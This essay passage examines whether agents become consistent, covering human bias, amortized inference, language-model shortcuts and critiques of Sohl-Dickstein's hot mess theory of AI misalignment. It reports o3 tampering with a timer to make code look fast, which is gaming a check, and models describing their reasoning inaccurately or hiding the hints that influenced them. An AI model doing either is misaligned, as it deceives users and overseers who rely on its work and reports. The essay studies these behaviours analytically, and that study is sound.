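
It is common knowledge that people nevertheless pursue long-term goals, but less research supports this than one might expect. None of these studies measured people's inconsistency and then followed them through a career. The closest substitute is household wealth, but not everyone is trying to get rich. Everyday examples are biased as well, because we remember the person who became a judge after thirty years and forget the classmates who gave up law in their second year. But the inference needs only the modest claim that inconsistent judgment is compatible with a lasting goal, and one such judge is enough to establish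 that. Anecdotes about successful people cannot show how often inconsistent agents keep their goals.

Some would say that the judge doesn't have a goal in the relevant sense. She wants to sit on the bench, but she also wants her children to do well and her friends to like her, and she gives up part of one for another nearly every week. Merenstein wanted both to give his patients the best care and to stay out of court, and he prioritized staying out of court. If people pursue many goals and trade them off like this, their careers are no evidence that an inconsistent agent could devote itself to a single outcome.

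The objection is right about devotion, but a weaker conclusion still holds. Like the courier who takes another street when the bridge is closed, the judge has a goal if she applies for another appointment after failing to get one. It need not be her only goal. Her other projects limit what she will sacrifice for her judicial career, and an agent with fewer projects might sacrifice more. So the human case shows that a goal can persist alongside conflicting judgments and competing goals, but it doesn't show how an inconsistent agent with a single goal would behave.

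The third claim is the weakest, because much of what keeps people pursuing their goals comes from outside them. Employers deduct pension contributions, and banks send reminders. People also have bodies whose needs recur in every setting, so someone who values her time differently at work and on holiday still gets hungry in both. Another agent might have none of these supports. Grace's imaginary machine, which tidies a house by following rules, has no way of learning from a loss and no record of earlier choices to be consistent with, and placing it among people who have both would not give it either.

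Still, some of these supports require little of the agent that uses them. A bank clerk who forgot everything overnight could manage a thirty-year mortgage until its last payment if the file were complete and he read it each morning. But the lasting goal would belong more to the bank than to the clerk.

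## Why quick judgments depend on context, and what would make them consistent

Much of what feels like judging a new case is recalling the result of an old one, which saves effort. Several cognitive scientists think this habit explains a good part of the bias in human judgment. If they are right, some of the conflicts between a person's judgments are side effects of saving effort this way. A trained neural network also reuses earlier work, so it is likely to have similar conflicts.

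### Reusing old answers

To infer, in this literature, is to work out from evidence how probable various hidden causes are. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

The numerator of Bayes' rule multiplies how well the hypothesis predicts the data by how probable it was beforehand, which is its base rate. The denominator adds up the same product for every possible hypothesis, and this sum can have too many terms to compute. Dasgupta's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, gives the example of guessing what else is in a room after seeing one object. With 1,000 kinds of object and 26 unseen objects, the sum covers 10⁷⁸ combinations.

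Amortized inference avoids most of that work by using what was learned from earlier questions to answer a new one. Accountants amortize the price of a machine by spreading it over the years of its use. The algorithms in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) similarly do heavy computation in advance, then use it to answer a wide range of questions quickly.

In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) looked for the same habit in people. They showed 146 participants a chart of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defected with probability 0.5. Every other officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected and 0.3 otherwise. Participants learned what some officers had done and judged whether another had defected.

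One question was about an officer in the middle of the chart, given what his two subordinates had done. A harder question was about the general, given what the same two subordinates and the general's other deputy had done. Someone who has already judged the middle officer can use that answer to work out the harder one, but any error in it will carry over. If all three known officers defected, the right answers are 0.84 for the middle officer and 0.80 for the general. Someone who put the middle officer at 0.60 and made no further mistakes would put the general at 0.73.

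Half the participants answered the easier question first. Gershman and Goodman put each person's answer to the easier question into the formula for the harder one and compared the result with the answer that person gave. The correlation was 0.28 in the easier-first group and −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the other group. In a second experiment, people who had answered the easier question first also sped up more on the harder one. The 0.28 correlation is small, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in people's answers, but a mind that treated each question separately would show no effect of order.

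The carry-over is easier to see when an experimenter pushes the first answer in a known direction. In *Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2018), Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues asked people to imagine that a friend is looking at a photo and mentions one thing in it, such as a table. People then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the photo was to also contain something beginning with C. One group got this plain question. For a second group, the question listed a chair, a computer and a curtain before adding "or any other object", and for a third it listed a cannon, a cow and a canoe instead. The probability being judged was the same in all three versions, but the average answers were 50 for the plain wording, 59 with the likely examples and 31 with the unlikely ones.

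To explain this, Dasgupta supposes that people estimate probabilities by calling examples to mind, each one leading to the next. Someone who starts from a chair tends to stay with it, since few objects are more probable near a table. Someone who starts from a canoe soon abandons it for something more plausible, such as a toothbrush, which doesn't begin with C. With enough examples, the starting point would no longer affect the estimate, but people stop before then.

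Everyone then answered the same plainly worded second question, about objects beginning with C or R. People who had read about cannons and cows gave an average of 46, compared with 57 for those who had started with the plain question. People who had read the likely examples averaged 58, though a finer analysis of individual answers found that those examples had a small effect of about 4 points.

A second experiment, with 80 people, tested whether people had simply repeated a high or low number, much as Ariely's students let two digits of a social security number affect what they would pay for a keyboard. It dropped the first letter from half of the second questions, so that someone asked about C would next be asked about T or R. If people were only repeating a number, the letters wouldn't matter. But people's errors on the two questions correlated at 0.41 when the letters overlapped and at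 only 0.15 when they didn't. Carry-over was also stronger when people had to remember three digits during the first question. That fits the idea that people store a conclusion and forget the examples behind it, since a distracted person thinks of fewer examples, reaches a more biased conclusion and then reuses it.

A third experiment tested whether people reuse an old answer only when it suits the new question, by changing the object in the photo between questions. The likely examples still raised the second answer if the new object was similar, as with a chair and then a book, but had no detectable effect if it was dissimilar, as with a chair and then a road. However, the difference between the two cases just missed statistical significance, and the unlikely examples had no lasting effect in either. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people reuse answers, but only weak evidence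 that they do so selectively. *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the first two experiments, presents the habit as a trade-off that makes thinking more efficient but introduces some bias.

### When a stored rule meets the wrong base rate

Those carry-over effects lasted for a minute or two. The same trade can shape a rule that someone uses for years.

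Suppose an apprentice mechanic works at a garage where noisy engines have either a worn bearing or a worn belt, and both are equally common. Cars squeal on starting 80 percent of the time if they have a worn bearing and 20 percent of the time if they have a worn belt. When she hears a squeal, she correctly puts the chance of a worn bearing at 80 percent. Then she moves to a garage where only 5 percent of noisy engines have a worn bearing.

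| Out of 1,000 noisy cars | First garage | Second garage |
|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 500 | 50 |
| Worn bearing and squeal | 400 | 40 |
| Worn belt | 500 | 950 |
| Worn belt and squeal | 100 | 190 |
| Chance that a squealing car has a worn bearing | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | 40 / 230 = 0.17 |
| Her answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Her rule is exact at the first garage but off by 63 percentage points at the second, where she will diagnose a worn bearing in 190 cars that don't have one. The squeal is equally strong evidence at both garages. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of a worn bearing by 4. At the first garage, the odds before the squeal were 1 to 1, so she got the right answer without considering them and never learned to include them.

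After a year at the second garage, she may learn another rule, that a squeal means 0.17, and associate it with that garage. Her estimates will then show context-bound incoherence. If somebody tows a squealing car from one garage to the other, her estimate will depend on which garage she is in, even though the car came from the same group of customers.

If she could store only one number for both garages, the best one would depend on how often she worked at each. If 19 of every 20 squealing cars she saw were at the first garage, the number with the smallest average squared error would be 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.17, or about 0.77. That is off by 0.03 in the common setting and 0.60 in the rare one. A learner with limited storage does well on average by getting the frequent questions nearly right and accepting large errors on the rare ones.

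*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to explain two findings that seem to contradict each other. In the 1960s Ward Edwards and his students drew poker chips from bags with known mixtures of red and blue, and asked people which kind of bag the chips came from. People changed their minds less than the chips warranted. A few years later, Kahneman and Tversky described a man called Jack, who is careful, ambitious and fond of carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and said that he came from a group of 100 lawyers and engineers. Some people read that the group had 30 engineers and others that it had 70. Their average estimates that Jack was an engineer were 50 and 55 percent. If 50 percent was right for the group with 30 engineers, the estimate for the group with 70 should have been 84 percent. People gave too little weight to the evidence in the poker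 chip experiments and too little to the base rate when judging Jack.

Dasgupta and colleagues propose that the brain learns a shortcut from the question to the answer, and tunes it so that its answers are as close as possible to the exact ones on average. The shortcut will neglect base rates if they have rarely made a difference in the questions someone meets, and will neglect the evidence if it has usually been weak. The learner doesn't need to be told the right answers, which is an advantage because people readily answer questions that have no known answer, while rival accounts of how people choose a rule of thumb usually require feedback.

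In an experiment that tested the theory, changing the mix of questions controlled which of the two sources people neglected. This strongly supports the mechanism within one session. The claim about biases that people bring into the laboratory depends on what questions they have met over their lives, which is much harder to measure.

### Bias as a good use of limited effort

Whether the mechanic's rule was a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. In *Resource-Rational Analysis*, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) propose comparing a mind with the best anyone could do with the same limited time and computing power. By this standard, the best available policy includes some bias.

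Suppose the mechanic needs 1 minute to apply her rule and 10 minutes to look up the garage's records and calculate properly. Using the rule in the wrong garage wastes an hour on average. If 1 squealing car in 20 comes from the unfamiliar group, the rule takes an average of 1 + 60/20 = 4 minutes a car, so she should use it even though she will be badly wrong about those cars. If 1 in 4 does, the rule takes 16 minutes and she should calculate. The two methods take the same time when the share is 15 percent.

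*The Bayesian brain*, a chapter of a textbook on computational neuroscience, derives a bias in the same spirit. It assumes that changing one's mind takes effort, and that the effort grows with the distance between the new belief and the old. (The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) Minimizing the total of error and effort gives

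belief after evidence ∝ P(evidence | cause)^(1/(1+λ)) × P(cause)

where λ is the price of effort. At λ = 0 this is Bayes' rule. At λ = 1 the evidence counts for the square root of its proper strength, so a squeal that should multiply the odds of a worn bearing by 4 multiplies them by 2, and the answer at the first garage falls from 0.80 to 0.67. This matches the direction of the errors with poker chips. When researchers fit the strength that people give to evidence and base rates across many such experiments, both come out below full strength, though the base rate is close to it.

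The approach is weak because a researcher can decide how heavily to weigh effort after seeing the behavior. That can make many biases look optimal, and a different weight would predict a different bias. Even a well-supported result of this kind holds only on average. A rule that saves the mechanic six minutes a car may be a bad choice if one of the rare cars it fails on is an ambulance.

### From brains to neural networks

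Training a neural network is amortization on a large scale. A program adjusts the network's parameters over a whole set of examples, and the network then answers each new question with one pass from input to output. *Hybrid predictive coding*, a paper on theories of the brain, calls the accuracy lost by sharing parameters among all the examples, instead of optimizing them for each one, the "amortisation gap". The mechanic's compromise of 0.77 has such a gap, which is small at one garage and large at the other.

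A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, however hard the question. If it has to answer at once, it must rely on patterns stored during training. If it reasons step by step first, each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a thousand tokens of reasoning give it a thousand passes before it answers. On the mechanic's problem, a model might write that 50 cars in 1,000 have a worn bearing, that 40 of those squeal, and that 190 of the others do too, then divide 40 by 230. Each step is a kind of arithmetic common in its training data. The model is still using stored patterns, but it has split an unusual question into common ones, much as Gershman and Goodman's participants reached the general by way of the middle officer.

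Several studies have found models relying on stored patterns. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on messages in a simple code that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding follows a fixed rule, so the content of the message shouldn't affect accuracy. GPT-4 got 51 percent right when the decoded message was a likely English sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. It made the opposite error to the mechanic's, giving too much weight to what is usually true and too little to the letters in front of it. A follow-up by the same researchers found that o1, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length, performed much better but still did better on likely text, though the effect was weaker.

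*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2025) traced how several language models add and multiply. It found that a small share of the neurons each responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and that the models had no general procedure for arithmetic. They reached the right answer when enough of the patterns pointed to it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found something similar in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it ends in 5. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1.

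The same study describes a stored rule that fails outside its usual setting. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined questions about people by default, and features that respond to familiar names switched that default off. This works well if the model usually has information about the people whose names are familiar. But when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model didn't have the answer.

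The comparison between language models and brains is partly an analogy. Gershman and Goodman's participants reused answers they had given minutes before. The nearest equivalent in a language model is an earlier answer in the same conversation, which stays in the input without changing the parameters. The learned shortcut in *A theory of learning to infer* is closer to training, but in that theory the brain approximates the probabilities of hidden causes. A language model starts out learning to predict text, and how far that leads it to estimate such probabilities is an open question. The resource-rational account doesn't automatically apply to language models either. A person can decide that a question isn't worth ten minutes of thought, but a network that answers in one pass can't make that choice, because its designers fixed the number of layers. Still, any system that compresses many past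 cases into one rule will be most accurate on cases like those, and a change of setting can make the rule inaccurate without any signal to the system.

### What more computation would fix

If a conflict comes from using a stored rule where it doesn't apply, thinking for longer should resolve it, provided the question has a right answer and the necessary information is available. The mechanic's two estimates for the towed car will agree if she asks where the car came from and does the calculation. In Dasgupta's account of the photo questions, the influence of the first example fades toward zero as people consider more examples.

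But extra thought corrects a bias only if it re-examines the step that caused it. Dasgupta simulated people who store a conclusion from the first question and reuse it in the second. Having them consider more examples for the second question did not reduce the inherited bias, because they spent the extra effort on objects beginning with R and reused the old estimate for C.

A similar limit appears in language models that reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Context still influenced the models' answers despite the extra computation, usually in a way that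 readers couldn't detect from the written reasoning. Longer reasoning may also add random variation, as Hägele and colleagues measured.

More computation does not by itself resolve conflicts between values. The agent that prices an hour of its time at $60 at work and $25 on holiday already judges each trade correctly by the price it is using, and no fact settles which price is right. To become consistent, it would have to compare the two contexts, notice that its prices differ, and want them to match. More computation only enables the comparison. If the agent used the extra computation within one context at a time, it would become more accurate about each price but remain just as inconsistent between them.

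### What exploitation would fix

The prospect of losses might give agents an incentive to become consistent, as in the money-pump argument. Grace lists three ways this incentive could have an effect: the agent might reform itself, the process that makes the agent might favor more coherent versions, or coherent agents might outcompete the others.

AI Impacts suggests that an agent can reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough for the problem to take priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. The agent with two prices could fail to meet any of these conditions. It may keep no record that covers both work and holidays. Its loss of $20 a round may seem small compared with an income of $200. It might conclude that the round was a success, since it was pleased with both trades. A language model whose parameters stay fixed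 after release can't rewrite its preferences, although the company that made it can change them when training its successor.

A person with consistent beliefs can still be exploited if those beliefs are inaccurate. At the second garage, the mechanic would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a squealing car has a worn bearing, but the ticket is worth 17 cents on average. Anyone who has read the garage's records could sell her tickets at 80 cents and gain an average of 63 cents on each.

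The best-known objection comes from Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), which argues that even if we know an agent is coherent, we can't predict anything about what it will do, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Grace illustrates the point with someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The airline might claim to have money-pumped her, but she wanted to see Paris and come back. If coherence is compatible with any behavior, it doesn't by itself imply dangerous behavior.

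Grace accepts that no behavior is logically ruled out and makes two replies. First, risk depends on probabilities, and a pressure toward coherence could make some behaviors much more common without making any impossible. Second, coherence depends on what is going on inside an agent as well as on what it does. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying a quiet hour. The other is stuck because he wants to climb a mountain and she wants to swim in the sea. Both cars look the same from outside, but the second is likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

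Grace's example closest to current software is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $1 a week more than he did at first, for morning classes he can't attend. These choices would maximize some utility function. But if the assistant wants its owner to have both a gym and money, and merely weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, then its wish for him to have money gives it a reason to weigh them consistently. Grace expects such a change to make an agent more effective at pursuing a goal, since it would mostly cut waste.

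This seems right, but it answers Shah only for agents that have something like internal preferences. We don't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. People's choices still violate expected utility theory in the Allais paradox, a pair of lottery problems from the 1950s. She adds that computers have sometimes quickly achieved what took humans that long, so human history is a weak guide to machines.

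In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. He argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else accept a series of choices that leaves it worse off. Some of them assume that the agent can rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent prefers a beach holiday with $100 to the same holiday without it, but has no preference between either of these and a week in the mountains. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the mountains would need the same utility as both beach holidays, which have different utilities. A trader might try to move the agent from the beach with $100 to the mountains, and from there to the beach without the $100. But if the agent refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down, it will reject the second trade and avoid the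 loss without having to rank every pair of options.

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) replied in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with such gaps can often do better by committing in advance to trades that fill the gaps, so some pressure may remain. Thornley's rule is still useful beyond the case he designed it for. The agent with two prices has no gap, because it has a definite price in each context. But if it remembers that it paid $50 for an hour at work, it can refuse to sell an hour for $30 on holiday, since that would leave it with less money than it started with and no more time. It could avoid the money pump and still value its time at $60 in one place and $25 in the other. Exploitation therefore gives an agent a reason to avoid the losses that conflicting judgments cause, but an agent with a good memory may be able to do that without resolving the conflict.

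Some conflicts would not face this pressure. An agent may value lives differently in medical and legal questions, but no trader can profit from that if nobody can buy in one setting and sell in the other. The pressure also doesn't apply to an agent whose values are about contexts. Grace's example is a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. If it really regards a Tuesday ball as a different good, it is already coherent and has no internal reason to change. But if the creature is someone's assistant, its owner might have reason to want a different one. If he refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the assistant buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them have done worse together than they could have.

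### What training on long tasks would fix

Owners and developers can reward systems for completing long tasks before a trader exposes such losses. In reinforcement learning, a program runs the model on a task, scores the result and adjusts the parameters to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a model mainly for correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, without showing it how to reason. During training, its answers grew longer, it began to recheck its steps, and its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent.

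In a task that takes hours, the setting changes while the goal stays the same. A model that is building a booking system reads a customer's email, writes code, runs tests and reads error messages. If it takes dates to mean day before month in the email and month before day in the code, the system will fail. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a contradiction that ruins the work, and training could halve that chance, the success rate would rise from 90 to 95 percent over 10 steps, and from 13 to 37 percent over 200 steps. Training therefore rewards consistency more strongly on longer tasks, until the tasks are so long that the model hardly ever succeeds and there is almost nothing to reward. This pressure is more direct than the threat of exploitation, because training changes the model's parameters whether or not the model detects any inconsistency. The length of task that models can complete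 has grown quickly.

Training pressure acts on whatever lowers reward within a task, including random slips, lost threads and clashes between steps. It need not make the model's underlying judgments agree, because the model can also learn to write down its decisions and look them up, and then its consistency lasts only as long as the notes do. Conflicts between tasks don't lower reward. If the model favors cheap suppliers when it writes purchasing software and local ones when it advises a charity, and each customer is satisfied, training won't reconcile the two preferences. The reward also doesn't favor goals that outlast a task, unless training rewards results that build up over many tasks. Without that, a model could become extremely persistent within each task and have no goal that carries over to the next.

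Training of this kind can also create a conflict between what a model says and what it does. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on some of its tasks. Asked to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the timer so that the program appeared fast. When METR then asked whether this was in line with what the user wanted, o3 said no ten times out of ten. A reward that depends on the timer reinforces the tampering regardless of that judgment. A developer who noticed could penalize the tampering. Rewarding the model only for consistency would be riskier, because it could get that reward just as well by learning to say that the user wants the tampering.

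## The claim that smarter agents are less coherent

In his 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be. He called this the hot mess theory. If losses and long tasks push agents toward consistency, the most capable agents should instead be the most consistent.

The essay's argument has two premises: that the fear of a misaligned superintelligence assumes a single-minded machine, and that the hot mess theory is true. If both hold, very intelligent machines are more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman skill.

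He had reasons for the second premise before he collected any data. People seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they sabotage themselves and change their objectives. Acting only to maximize one utility function is a very strong constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as systems become more complex. Training on a fixed objective doesn't guarantee this kind of behavior. Developers train a language model to predict text, but people then use it for tasks where that objective no longer applies. In reinforcement learning, one network often chooses actions while a second estimates how good they are. Both change as they learn, so the objective for the first network keeps changing.

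When the essay appeared on LessWrong, several commenters rejected the first premise. One was planning for AIs about as messy as humans, at least at first. Another said the worry is about any system that pursues objectives, however complicated. The premise does describe arguments that begin with a perfect utility maximizer, which Grace also criticizes, but many people who worry about AI don't rely on those arguments. So even if smarter agents are less coherent, the essay answers only some of the arguments for AI risk.

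### Ranking sixty things

There is no agreed way to measure intelligence or coherence in things as different as an ant and a government, so Sohl-Dickstein asked fourteen scientists for their judgments. He thought this reasonable because the argument about superintelligence relies on the same fuzzy concepts. All the scientists had or were working toward a doctorate, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

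Four people listed 60 entities between them. One listed well-known machine-learning models, another non-human organisms, another well-known people, and another institutions such as corporations, governments and nonprofits. Five scientists, including the one who had listed the organisms, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein used separate groups so that the raters wouldn't think about how the two might be related. He also didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the starting order for each rater.

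Raters were to judge intelligence by an entity's capability, ignoring how effectively it uses that intelligence. He phrased the coherence question in three ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous. Raters were to consider how well an entity's behavior fits "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well it fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". For machine-learning models, they were to consider behavior in use, not during training.

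Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings and plotted intelligence against coherence. Among living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models alike, the smarter the raters thought something was, the less coherent they thought it was. But at the same estimated intelligence, they considered models far less coherent than living creatures. He suggests that evolution may explain the difference, since greater intelligence lasts in a species only if its members use it to survive and reproduce. He also wonders whether institutions' internal rules let them direct many people toward a more coherent goal than one person could manage. If so, he thinks, AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make each model more powerful.

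The evidence for people is weaker than for the other groups. The scientist who chose the people didn't want to name anyone widely considered stupid, so the list runs only from about average intelligence upward. The essay plots people together with other living creatures, and a LessWrong commenter who looked at the people separately saw little support for the theory. But a real pattern could be hard to see in such a narrow range, so this isn't much evidence against the theory either.

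The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein says the negative relation between the two holds despite this disagreement, since the error bars on his averages are smaller than the effect. But he warns that the disagreement should make people suspicious of what the coherence question measured.

He calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, because it collected subjective judgments from a small group of similar people who all knew him. He adds that his conclusion could be wrong even if the survey is right. For example, the trend might reverse at some level of intelligence, because a sufficiently intelligent agent could examine its own behavior and make itself more coherent. He thinks people may do something like this when they form organizations with a mission. He would treat it as a warning sign if AI systems started to become more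 coherent as they became smarter.

### What the raters may have been ranking

Several LessWrong commenters suspected that raters had judged how easy a thing is to describe. A ball rolling downhill follows a simple rule, minimizing its potential energy, and nobody would call it a hot mess. One commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it is thirsty, but it still seems coherent because a simple description covers everything it does. A rat might well learn to use the lever, but it seems messier because it needs a more complicated description.

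Sohl-Dickstein concedes something close to this. He writes that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of their actions because crows are smarter. The best defense of the survey is that its question mentioned self-undermining behavior, and an oak tree doesn't undermine itself. But that defense makes the result less relevant to AI. An oak has no plans to undermine, so ranking it as more coherent than a rat is weak evidence of what happens to an agent's goal as the agent gets smarter.

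A different explanation accepts that smarter agents make messier mistakes. They have more possible actions, which makes it harder to choose well. A person who leaves a window open while the heater is running looks muddled, but a thermostat in the same room only looks limited. On this account, as an agent becomes more intelligent, its best performance improves faster than its typical performance, so it could fall further short of its best and still do better than a simpler agent. Another commenter suggested that smarter things behave in more varied ways because they live in more varied environments, but someone replied that ants live in far more habitats than sloths do.

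The scientists' choice of institutions may also have affected the result. A commenter argued that they listed institutions people had heard of, and that both intelligence and coherence help an institution become known. Suppose there are 100 institutions, with 25 of each kind: clever and coherent, clever and messy, dull and coherent, dull and messy. Half of the clever ones and half of the dull ones are coherent, so intelligence and coherence are unrelated. Now suppose the 25 dull and messy ones fail before anyone hears of them. Half of the clever institutions on the list are still coherent, but all of the dull ones are. Statisticians call this collider bias, and it produces a negative relation that doesn't exist among institutions in general.

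Sohl-Dickstein asked for "diverse" institutions, but anyone making a list from memory will write down names they know. He did ask for well-known models and people, so the objection may apply to them even more. It is much less convincing for plants and animals, as the commenter pointed out. Ants and oaks are everywhere, so people would have heard of them however clever or coherent they were. But the objection about simple descriptions is strongest for those organisms. Neither objection accounts for the whole result, but together they offer another explanation for most of it.

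It also isn't obvious that coherence means anything for some of the models. One commenter doubted that anyone could say what an image classifier like ResNet-18 wants, or whether it is more coherent than CLIP, which matches images to text. The intelligence ranking, on which raters agreed better, contains some odd judgments too. Someone who examined the survey data reported that only two of the five raters had ranked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, as more intelligent than an oak tree.

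Another objection is that the three phrasings of the coherence question have different meanings. A compulsive gambler's behavior may fit a single utility function quite well, since nearly everything he does brings him closer to the next bet. He is also ruining his marriage and his finances, which most people would call self-undermining. A rater who thinks mainly of the first phrasing would rank him as coherent, while one who thinks of the third would rank him near the bottom. Some of the disagreement between raters may come from this, and some from the difference between relative and absolute coherence.

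Random disagreement among raters would have weakened the relation, since noise tends to hide patterns. This is a fair defense of Sohl-Dickstein, but it doesn't help if most raters shared a misreading. He proposes giving raters different definitions and seeing how the relation changes. A survey could also ask how simple each entity's behavior is to describe, then check whether smarter entities still seem less coherent than less smart ones whose behavior is equally simple.

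### A single cell with inconsistent preferences

Biologists have tested whether some simple organisms choose consistently, and the results don't fit well with the idea that simpler creatures are more coherent. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain. It sends out tendrils to look for food and avoids bright light, which damages it. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) offered it foods that varied in quality and in how brightly lit they were.

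Yong's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes a test in which slime moulds could choose between a dark patch with 3 percent oatmeal and a brightly lit patch with 5 percent. They chose each equally often. The researchers then added a dark patch with only 1 percent oatmeal, which was worse than the dark patch already there. The slime moulds mostly ignored the new patch, but about 80 percent now chose the 3 percent patch and about 20 percent the 5 percent patch. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports this kind of shift in slime moulds that the researchers had starved.

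No fixed ranking of the three foods can produce this pattern. Even if half the slime moulds always preferred the dark 3 percent patch and half always preferred the bright 5 percent one, adding a third food could only draw some of them away from those two. It could not raise the 3 percent patch's share from half to 80 percent. The pattern violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the economists' rule that adding an option should not change the preference between the others. The slime moulds ranked the foods consistently when they chose between two at a time, so their preferences were not circular. The conflict appeared when the third food was added.

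Yong explains how a cell without a brain can behave this way. Each part of the cell contracts and expands rhythmically, faster near food and slower in bright light, and affects the parts next to it. The cell's movement is the combined result. The cell doesn't need to give each food a value of its own, and comparing two foods takes less computation than judging each on an absolute scale. Quick human judgments may depend on context for a similar reason.

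Animals with brains don't necessarily do worse on such tests. Bateson (2002) gave starlings a choice among food sources that differed in how much the number of pellets varied. The birds' preferences were not circular, and adding a third source did not make them choose any existing one more often overall. It did strengthen their preference for their favorite over their second favorite, but this is a milder effect of context than the slime mould's. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a nest site can, in some situations, avoid the slime mould's kind of inconsistency. These experiments used different options and methods, so we can't use them to rank a cell, a bird and an ant colony by coherence, but they give no sign that consistency falls as organisms become more complex.

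A defender of the survey could reply that the raters were judging how an organism lives, not how it chooses among three patches of oatmeal. That is reasonable, particularly since the slime mould is consistent in simpler choices. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on its abilities, it reliably picks the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as calories or light. The conflict arose when the better food came with worse light, so the cell had to weigh food against light.

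The changing choices may not be incoherent. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows mathematically that an animal gathering food at the highest possible rate can have circular preferences and can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This can happen because an option available now may be about to disappear, and the options in view can indicate what food will be available soon. For example, a hiker who would normally stop for a slow meal might eat a quick snack after noticing a poor food stall ahead. He wouldn't eat at the stall, but it suggests a village with better ones. Adding the stall changed what was at stake, so it doesn't count as a change of context. It is unclear whether this explains the slime mould's behavior, since the model shows only that such an explanation is possible.

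Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, tested the slime mould on the two-armed bandit problem, in which an agent must divide its effort between learning which of two options is better and using what it has learned. The slime mould compared the options' relative quality, combined information from repeated samples, and made good use of the better site. It could pursue food even though it compared options instead of giving each a fixed value.

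### Whether incoherence makes a stronger agent safe

Even if smarter agents are less coherent despite these objections, the essay still needs an argument that incoherence makes them safer. A LessWrong commenter attacked this step with a parody in which amoebas worry that a human, told to maximize food production, will wipe them out with bleach and soap and cover the Earth in crops. One amoeba has surveyed microbes, humans and human organizations and found that the smarter ones are less coherent, so it concludes that humans are unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal with more than an amoeba's ability.

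The amoeba comparison is wrong because an agent doesn't have to be more coherent than its victims to harm them. People kill amoebas by wiping down a kitchen counter, often without knowing they are there. The commenter adds that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, might rank as less coherent than a simple image classifier but would still beat weaker opponents. The US Congress might rank near the bottom for coherence, yet its laws bind everyone in the country.

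Sohl-Dickstein can fairly answer that he never said incoherent agents were harmless. He predicted accidents, and the death of an amoeba on a kitchen counter is an accident for the amoeba. This reply saves his distinction between two kinds of failure but makes it less reassuring. He concludes that people should worry less about existential risk from misaligned AI, but the amoeba example shows that the weaker party can lose everything in an accident too. According to Jakub's *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein later said on Twitter that losing control of a collection of hot messes seemed worryingly plausible.

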